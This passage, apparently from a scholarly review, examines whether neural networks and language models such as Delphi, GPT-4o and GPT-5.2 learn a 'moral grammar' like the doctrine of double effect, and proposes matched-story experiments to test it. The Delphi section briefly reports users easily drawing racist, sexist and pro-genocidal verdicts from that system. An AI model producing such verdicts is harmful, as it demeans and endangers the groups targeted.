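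Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the results of Kallini and colleagues prove little. Several of the altered versions were almost as easy to learn as English. One of the hard ones was a random shuffle, which left nothing to learn. Another shuffled the words of each sentence into a fixed order that depended on the sentence's length, so the model in effect had to learn many languages at once. Futrell and Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, reply that every altered version was harder to learn than English. They also mention a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as fast and as accurately as real Italian.

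Larger comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and found that it generally learned each one better than its own altered versions. The separation was less clear across languages, since real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for it than lightly shuffled English. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) used nine languages and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the impossible versions just as easily as the real ones. The results differ partly because Yang and colleagues mostly used shuffles, while Ziv and colleagues included milder changes, such as swapping the first and third tokens of a sentence.

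Even reversal gives conflicting results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2's prediction error was more than twice as high for reversed sentences as for natural ones. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, put its perplexity on fully reversed English only 1% above normal. They also tried larger models, including the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows how much each alteration raised perplexity:

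| Alteration to English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed after a random point | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |

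Larger models learn every kind of altered language better, except those with purely random changes. But the Qwen models had already been trained on enormous amounts of real language before they were given any altered sentences, so their results don't show which languages they could have learned without that earlier training.

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages* (2025) defends this line of work partly by arguing that it would be unethical to expose children only to an impossible language. It would also be unethical to raise children on an unnatural morality, so researchers who want to know whether a learner favours natural moral rules will also have to use networks. The lesson they should take from the work on shuffled languages is that an unnatural rule must be no more complicated than the natural one.

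### Delphi

The best-known attempt to train a network on moral judgments is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments by ordinary people about everyday situations. They cite Rawls as a model for this approach because he proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's moral opinions from the bottom up.

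A user types in a short description of an act and Delphi returns a verdict. Delphi labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as fine, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It labels mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but as fine for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. On cases from the Norm Bank that Jiang and colleagues had kept out of training, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 without such training.

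The bear examples appear to show separable elements being recombined, as the generative claim requires. But the held-out cases came from the same collection as the training cases. The 1.7 million training judgments may have included close matches for most of the held-out cases, so a high score doesn't show whether the network learned a set of rules or relied on similarity to training cases. To find out, researchers would have to exclude a whole type of case from training and then test the network on it.

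Delphi also had much more help than a child. It started as a language model with 11 billion parameters and extra training in common sense, and was then trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. A child would have to hear about 360 a day, or one every two or three waking minutes, to receive that many by the age of 13.

Some of its failures suggest that it had not found the rule behind the examples. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that it struggled with unlawful acts. Its makers point out, for example, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that it judged spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and only $15 billion wasteful. Users also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers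 from it, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is biased and inconsistent, and they conclude that machines need explicit moral teaching. They published a journal version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. An average score of 92.8% can hide bias and inconsistency because most everyday situations are easy. A network could misjudge every case that depends on the difference between a means and a side effect and still score well if such cases were rare in the collection.

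### Training on some moral cases and testing on others

More recent experiments test performance on new cases more closely. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained the language model BERT on 7,500 situations labelled with the moral value at stake, such as respect for authority. Its accuracy was clearly lower on situations it hadn't seen. The paper's explanation is that situations with very different meanings can share a label. For instance, throwing a child out of his own birthday party gets the same label as acts that have nothing to do with parties. We would expect this result from a learner that relies on similar wording, though BERT is weak by current standards.

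*MoralReason* (2025) reports more success. It added utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethics reasoning to 680 morally ambiguous scenarios. After training, models followed the assigned approach more closely in scenarios outside the training set. Their scores on the paper's measure of agreement rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

Such training teaches a model to apply a theory philosophers have already stated, whereas the poverty argument is about operative principles. A new scenario can also have the same structure as one the model has already seen. For example, replacing the train in Bystander with a runaway lorry changes nearly every word of the scenario but not its act tree.

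A method in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) could help control structure. The researchers used a language model to extract dilemmas from four classic books and translate each into logical statements: a description of the situation and two duties. A program then checked that either duty could be fulfilled in that situation, but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The same approach could check whether the harm in a story is a means to the good outcome by testing whether that outcome would still happen without the harm.

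### An experiment that would bear on the hypothesis

For a decisive test, researchers would train a network from scratch on about as much language as a child gets, perhaps 50 to 100 million words of transcribed conversation and children's stories. They would delete any passage that states the principle of double effect or discusses trolley cases, but keep the scoldings, apologies and fairy tales.

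They could then read off the network's verdicts without teaching it the answers, much as BLiMP does for grammar. After each short story, they would compute

s = log P("That was wrong" | story) − log P("That was fine" | story),

where P is the probability the network gives to each sentence as the next one. A higher s means stronger condemnation. If two stories have the same outcome and nearly the same words, a difference in s must come from the structure of the act or from the few words that differ, and researchers can average out the wording over many pairs.

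The stories should be about things children know. Suppose a stream is about to wash away five children's sandcastles on a beach:

| | The loss of one castle is a means | The loss of one castle is a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | Mia pushes Tom's castle into the stream to block it | Mia digs a channel that sends the stream into Tom's castle |
| Not acting | Mia could hold up Tom's castle but lets it fall in, so that it will block the stream | Mia is busy protecting the five castles and lets Tom's fall |

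To test whether the network recombines elements, researchers would add stories with verdicts for three of these types, in many settings, and leave out the fourth, in which Mia lets Tom's castle fall so that it will block the stream. A network that relies on overall resemblance would probably give this story a verdict similar to the one for the other failure to act. A network that has learned how using something as a means affects the verdict should give a harsher one. The hardest part would be finding and removing stories of the fourth type that are already in the training text, such as a fairy tale in which a king lets a rival drown to win a throne.

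The experiment also needs an unnatural rule as a control. A second network would learn from the same stories with the verdicts swapped, so that harm as a side effect was bad and harm as a means was fine. This rule is exactly as complicated as the natural one, whereas a language with a different shuffle for every sentence length is more complicated than a natural language. Both networks should learn an invented word for the verdict, such as "plockish", instead of "wrong", because the rest of the training text would still express ordinary moral attitudes.

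If the network learned the means distinction from the child-sized text and applied it to the missing type, general learning would be enough on that evidence, and premise 3 of the poverty argument would fail for double effect. If it also learned the exchanged rule just as quickly, it would have no bias towards double effect, and something else would have to explain why none of the societies surveyed reverses the distinction. If it learned the natural rule much faster, either the network's design or the surrounding text would have to favour that rule. Researchers could tell which by training a fresh network on the sandcastle stories alone.

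If a network failed to learn moral competence from a limited amount of text, the result would be harder to interpret than a success. It would give nativists better evidence than they have now, especially if the same network succeeded with a hundred times as much text. But the network might have failed because it learned only from text, while children can also see things like who is crying.

Researchers could learn more from the experiment by varying how many stories condemn someone for using another person for a greater good, from none to several thousand. At some number, the network might begin to reject pushing the man in Footbridge. They could then compare that number with how many such stories children hear. The Bayesian learner that chose among four ready-made rules needed only one such story, but a network that has to find the rule itself would surely need more.

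Researchers have run parts of this experiment, but apparently not all of it. The closest attempt is *Mini Minds*, by Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), who trained two very small models on the 10 million words of the BabyLM challenge and tested them on ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Bebeshka, which was also trained on ETHICS's labelled examples, scored 64.6% on questions about justice and 71.4% on questions about duties. Zlata, which was given only 15 examples per task, scored 50.7% and 49.6%, close to chance, but reached 72% on matching people's behaviour to character traits.

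Proskurina and colleagues compare these results with GPT-3's 15.2% on justice and 15.9% on duties. Guessing would get about half of such two-way questions right, so GPT-3's figures probably come from stricter scoring, and the comparison doesn't show that the small models were better. Bebeshka's higher scores came after further training on labelled answers, so they don't show what can be learned from the child-sized text alone. The tests also held out no combination of means, side effects and omissions, and neither model was trained on an unnatural rule. Training time shouldn't prevent researchers from adding these parts, since Bebeshka's initial training took four hours on four processors, but writing thousands of matched stories and searching the text for similar ones would take much longer.

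## Language models' verdicts on new dilemmas

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from far more text than a child encounters, so they can't show what a child could learn. Their verdicts are still relevant to the claim that moral competence generalizes from finite data. If a network without built-in moral rules gives sensible verdicts on dilemmas unlike any in its training text, it has learned something that applies beyond those examples and might resemble a moral grammar.

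### Why an answer to Footbridge proves little

A chatbot's answer about whether Frank may push the man off the bridge reveals little, because its training text almost certainly included the usual verdict. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, didn't need to describe the case. Their prompt began "You know the Footbridge Dilemma" and asked whether to push the person. They sent this prompt, and a similar one about Bystander, 1,000 times each to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and o1-mini (September 2024 version).

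| | Yes | No | Other answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Bystander, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o's answers follow the familiar contrast between levers and bridges, but a model that had merely memorised what people usually say about these cases would answer the same way. By contrast, o1-mini, which generates some reasoning before it replies, approved of the push about 60% of the time, leaving out refusals. Pfeffer and colleagues ask whether better logical abilities make models more utilitarian. Comparing two models can't settle that, since they may differ in many other ways, but the verdict on a famous case evidently depends a lot on which version of a model one asks.

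Researchers who reuse published test stories have the same problem. *A moral Turing test* reports that two old GPT-3.5 models reproduced the difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas, but it used Greene's scenarios. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave the exact wording of dilemmas from earlier studies to ChatGPT and Anthropic's Sonnet. Some of those studies were still under review, so their stories were less likely to be in the models' training data.

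### A matched pair

A fair test needs new stories in pairs that differ in one structural feature, along with rewordings that leave the structure alone. Here is one such story:

Five walkers are asleep in a mountain hut, and a broken stove is filling their room with deadly fumes. Rosa is outside and can't get in. She can open a vent, but this won't clear the room, and it will let some of the fumes into the back room, where a sixth walker, Karl, is asleep. The fumes will make Karl cough and leave him ill for months. The vent will also rattle, and only the rattling, not Karl's coughing, will be loud enough to wake the five, who can then get out.

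The second version replaces "rattling" in the last sentence with "coughing". In the first version, the five would wake even if the back room were empty, so what happens to Karl is a side effect. In the second, Rosa's plan works only because the fumes reach Karl and make him cough. If exposing him to the fumes counts as battery, the battery has moved from a side branch of the act tree to the path that leads to the rescue. Both versions have the same movement by Rosa, the same harm and the same number of people saved, and neither uses the word "means".

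| Change to the story or question | Act tree | Verdict a moral grammar predicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Rattling" becomes "coughing" | harm becomes a means | harsher |
| The wind opens the vent and Rosa leaves it open | action becomes omission | milder, if the grammar has the action principle |
| The hut becomes a houseboat and Rosa becomes Imran | same | same |
| "Is it wrong?" replaces "Is it permissible?" | same | same |
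| The answer options swap places | same | same |

Researchers would need people to judge the stories too, because adults distinguish only slightly between means and side effects when nobody touches the victim. A model that barely distinguished them might therefore be close to the human average. They would also need many pairs of stories, because a model might simply give harsher verdicts on stories that stress coughing.

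For *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) used a language model to generate 144 dilemmas by combining 16 scenarios from older psychological tests with nine factors, such as emotions or legality. They took another 200 from Reddit. The generated stories are new texts, but a model's training data might still include many dilemmas with the same structure.

### Agreement with the average person

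Language models have done best at matching average human ratings. In 2023 Danica Dillion and her colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 30 of the scenarios and four models, and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

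These figures are less impressive than they look, because the 30 acts are either clearly good, such as rescuing a kitten, or clearly bad, such as shaking a baby. On a scale from −4 to +4, the average human rating was above 2 for every good act and at or below −1.9 for every bad one. Giving every good act one score and every bad act another would produce a correlation of about 0.99 with the human ratings. A model could therefore reach these figures without ranking the bad acts by severity, let alone distinguishing means from side effects.

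Harder choices reveal more disagreement. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, adapted the Moral Machine's dilemmas, in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. They wrote 460 short dilemmas, translated them into 107 languages and presented each with the groups in both orders. They tested 19 models, including several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, as well as GPT-3, GPT-4 (June 2023) and GPT-4o mini (July 2024).

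The researchers measured six preferences in each model, such as how often it spared humans over pets or the young over the old. They then calculated the distance between those six numbers and the human ones, on a scale from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. GPT-4o mini did worst, mainly because its choices were too uniform. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people don't.

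The six preferences concern who gets hurt, and most of them are not part of Mikhail's rules. An act tree for hitting a boy has the same structure as one for hitting an old man. A model could therefore match people's preferences perfectly on this test without distinguishing harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, and a model that followed the principle of double effect could still do badly.

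Averages also hide differences between people. Kumar and Jurgens asked speakers of six languages to choose between two actions in each of their dilemmas, and found that the respondents chose the first and second actions almost equally often. They take this as a sign that preferences vary, but the totals would also be even if everyone agreed on the first action in half of the dilemmas and on the second in the other half. Their task of predicting a particular person's choices from information about her values is more useful, because each person is supposed to have her own moral grammar. They report that moral context helped the three language models they tested, but conclude that the models still need more specialised methods.

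### Means, side effects and omissions

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, came closer to testing structure. They started from causal diagrams in which an act either causes a harm that leads to the good outcome (harm as a means) or causes the harm and the good outcome separately (harm as a side effect). They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether the agent acted or failed to stop someone else from acting.

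The June 2023 release of GPT-4 filled in the details to produce 50 stories in eight versions each, or 400 test items. One hundred people, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 judged ten of the stories, in versions with mild harms and benefits.

People rated harm as less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. The estimated effect was 0.09 for means (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16) and 0.24 for avoidability (0.18 to 0.31). Both models also rated harm as less permissible in these cases. Neither model showed a clear difference between actions and omissions. Fränken and colleagues report no credible difference for people either, but their interval, from 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero and suggests that people found the actions slightly more permissible than the omissions, the opposite of the usual finding. They point out that the omissions consisted of not stopping another person,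 which may seem different from not interfering with a runaway trolley.

The result for means is consistent with a moral grammar, but it could also come from the stories' wording, which labels the means explicitly. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, and the text reads "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities". A model that had learned to respond negatively to that phrase would give harsher ratings without building an act tree. The harm in this story, the residents' disappointment, is also an odd example of a means. The work requires closing the park for a while, but it would improve the facilities just as much if no residents were disappointed.

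GPT-4 couldn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote both versions of a pair at once, so the researchers had to generate them separately. Its verdicts could still have reflected the distinction. Most people can't explain the principle of double effect either, and many would probably struggle to write matched stories about it.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

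This is compatible with Fränken and colleagues' findings. A model can recommend inaction in most dilemmas because it gives cautious advice, and still judge a harmful omission, after the fact, as harshly as an equally harmful action. The action principle is about how harmful actions and omissions are judged, so a preference for inaction is only indirect evidence that a model follows it.

### Small changes that should matter

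A model with something like a moral grammar should change its verdict when a single word changes what an agent is trying to do. Schröder and colleagues tested this by rewriting their 30 scenarios so that the wording stayed almost the same but the meaning changed. They collected ratings from 374 people, half of the scenarios' readers seeing the original wording and the rest the new one, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 with extra training on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. The arrows show how the average rating changed:

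| Change | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running in it to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

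Across all scenarios, people's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points. The models' ratings changed by 0.42 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. For the new wordings, the correlation between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalize from similar wording instead of similar meaning. This is hard to dispute for GPT-4o mini, whose rating hardly changed when "shave" replaced "shame". That replacement changes the agent's end, which an act tree has to record. Models whose ratings shifted more must have detected more of the difference.

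Some of the new sentences are bizarre, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and a model might treat them as misprints. People may also have mentally corrected some of them, despite instructions that strange words weren't errors. For example, people gave a positive rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection". All four models were fairly small or old by 2026, so stronger ones might give different results.

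### Small changes that should not matter

Models' verdicts also change in response to morally irrelevant details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" alone changed models' responses. They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments cannot be upheld, because the researchers had mistaken reactions to the layout for moral preferences.

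Cheung and colleagues found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. Most of the models tended to answer "no", while people did not. Suppose a model says yes to "Should Rosa open the vent?" 20% of the time and to "Should Rosa leave the vent shut?" 40% of the time. It seems to favour leaving the vent shut 80% of the time on the first question, but only 40% on the second. The average, 60%, is a fairer estimate of its preference for inaction. A researcher who asked only the first question would report a much stronger omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore sets out to measure omission bias independently of framing.

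Models' answers are fairly consistent across longer paraphrases. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models five paraphrases of each dilemma in 14 languages. At least four of the five answers agreed for 75.9% of the dilemmas, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses. For the other dilemmas, about a quarter of the total, the answers split three to two.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies: GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and versions of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Each model had to say which of two wrongs was worse. Across the study, the wrongs violated seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for others' physical safety. If a model ranks betrayal as worse than unfairness and unfairness as worse than disobedience, it should also rank betrayal as worse than disobedience. Choices that always follow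 this pattern are transitive. If a model's choices are not transitive, no set of wrongness scores can explain them all.

Each model faced 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity with the two wrongs in either order. Wasson and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. The more probable choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 sets. In only eight of those sets, the model also gave the favoured choice a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the first test and six passing the second.

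A model is very unlikely to pass even the first test by luck. Seven principles form 21 pairs, so random picks would produce a consistent ranking with a probability of 7!/2²¹, or about once in 416 sets. But a model could also pass by favouring whichever wrong came first, if the pairs listed the principles in a regular sequence. Its ranking would then reverse when the order was reversed, and one of Grok's rankings did almost completely reverse. Reversing the order changed the result at 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. GPT-5.2 gave the same result in both orders at three of its six severity levels.

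Averaging hid all this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's 12 sets, four of the five models showed neat and nearly identical rankings, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people give the same first and last places. An invented example with three wrongs, A, B and C, shows how averages can create such a ranking:

| Probability of choosing the first as worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
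|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

In the first set, A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. The second set reverses all three results. The average of the two sets still gives a consistent ranking of A, B and C, although neither set does.

Failing this test doesn't rule out a moral grammar, because rules that only sort acts into forbidden, permissible and obligatory don't have to rank forbidden acts by how bad they are. But the doctrine of double effect does require some weighing of good against harm. People's verdicts, including philosophers', also depend on the order in which they see the cases, so only the size of the effect could distinguish the models from people.

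The test also recorded each model's answer before it could generate any reasoning. This may understate what the models can do, since other studies have found that models reach different conclusions when they reason first. But universal moral grammar is about quick verdicts, and an immediate answer is closer to those. A model that writes several paragraphs first can apply a principle it learned from philosophy texts.

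### What developers add afterwards

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it to behave like a helpful and inoffensive assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers. Its verdicts may therefore depend as much on this fine-tuning as on the moral judgments in the original text.

According to 404 Media, Cheung and colleagues think that fine-tuning may have introduced or amplified the bias towards "no". This is plausible, because an assistant that discourages drastic action is unlikely to embarrass the company that made it. In earlier work described by The Decoder, Nino Scherrer and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another even on ambiguous dilemmas. They attributed the agreement to training on human preferences. If they are right, agreement between companies' models is not good evidence that different learners arrive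 at the same moral grammar from ordinary text.

Fine-tuning can also hide a model's verdicts by making it refuse to answer. Jin and colleagues altered four openly available models to refuse less, and the models' choices became closer to people's. A defender of moral grammar might reasonably compare this to removing a performance limit, but the choices concerned whom to spare, so we can't infer anything about double effect from the closer match.

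Researchers can separate the two sources by giving a model matched pairs like Rosa's before and after fine-tuning. If the model distinguishes means from side effects only after fine-tuning, the distinction came from the developers' training, or at least needed that training to show up in its answers. If the model already makes the distinction before fine-tuning, it learned it from the text.

### Looking for an act tree inside a model

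Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors, including Levine and May, draw on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in their roadmap for evaluating models' moral competence, published in *Nature* (2026). *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises one of their main worries, the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath. Fluent performance can make a language model's knowledge look better than it is, whereas in linguistics performance usually makes a speaker's knowledge look worse.

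*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further problems from the roadmap: moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. Haas and colleagues recommend both confirmatory tests and adversarial tests, which are designed to make an apparent competence fail. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) adds that most tests use stories that already highlight the morally relevant facts. The vent story and trolley stories share this fault.

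Behavioural tests can only narrow down what is going on inside a model, but researchers can also examine the numbers it computes as it processes a sentence. In 2022 Patrick Schramowski and his colleagues reported a "moral direction" in such numbers, a scale along which acceptable acts tend to lie towards one end and unacceptable acts towards the other. This is much less than an act tree, because a single score can show that an act is bad without showing which event caused which or what the agent was trying to achieve.

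To look for an act tree, researchers could train a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal numbers whether the harm in a story is a means. They would then test it on stories with different settings and vocabulary, to check that it hadn't merely learned to spot words like "coughing". Even if the classifier succeeded, the model might not use this information in its verdicts. To find out, researchers could copy the relevant numbers from the coughing story into the model while it processes the rattling one. If the verdict became harsher but the model still gave the right number of people in danger, the numbers would be playing roughly the role that Mikhail assigns to the structural description. None of the behavioural studies described here included such a test.

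### A moral grammar or a blend of known verdicts

The main alternative to a learned moral grammar is that models interpolate, giving each new case a verdict between those of similar cases in the training text. Interpolation explains GPT-4o mini's ratings of the altered sentences very well. A sentence about running a marathon in order to win closely resembles one about cheating in a marathon, and the model gave them almost the same score. Interpolation also explains why models match average ratings so closely on familiar kinds of act.

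But interpolation predicts different verdicts depending on what counts as similar. A model that compared only words would treat the rattling and coughing stories as nearly identical, while one that compared causes and aims would treat them as very different, and its verdicts might be indistinguishable from those of a moral grammar. The larger shifts in Llama's ratings suggest that at least some models respond to more than shared words, though not in the same way as people.

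Researchers could use matched pairs to find where a model goes wrong if they also asked a nonmoral question, such as whether the five walkers would still wake if the back room were empty. A model that answered incorrectly would lack the description of the act that moral rules need. A model that always answered correctly but gave the same verdict on both stories would have the description but lack the rule, or at least not apply it. If a model answered correctly and judged the coughing version more harshly, across many settings and regardless of the order of the options, interpolation between similar wordings would no longer be a credible explanation for its verdicts.

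Of the models with published results here, GPT-5.2 seems the most likely to pass, since its choices were the most consistent. But Wasson and colleagues didn't vary whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and the models that Fränken and colleagues tested on that distinction date from 2023.
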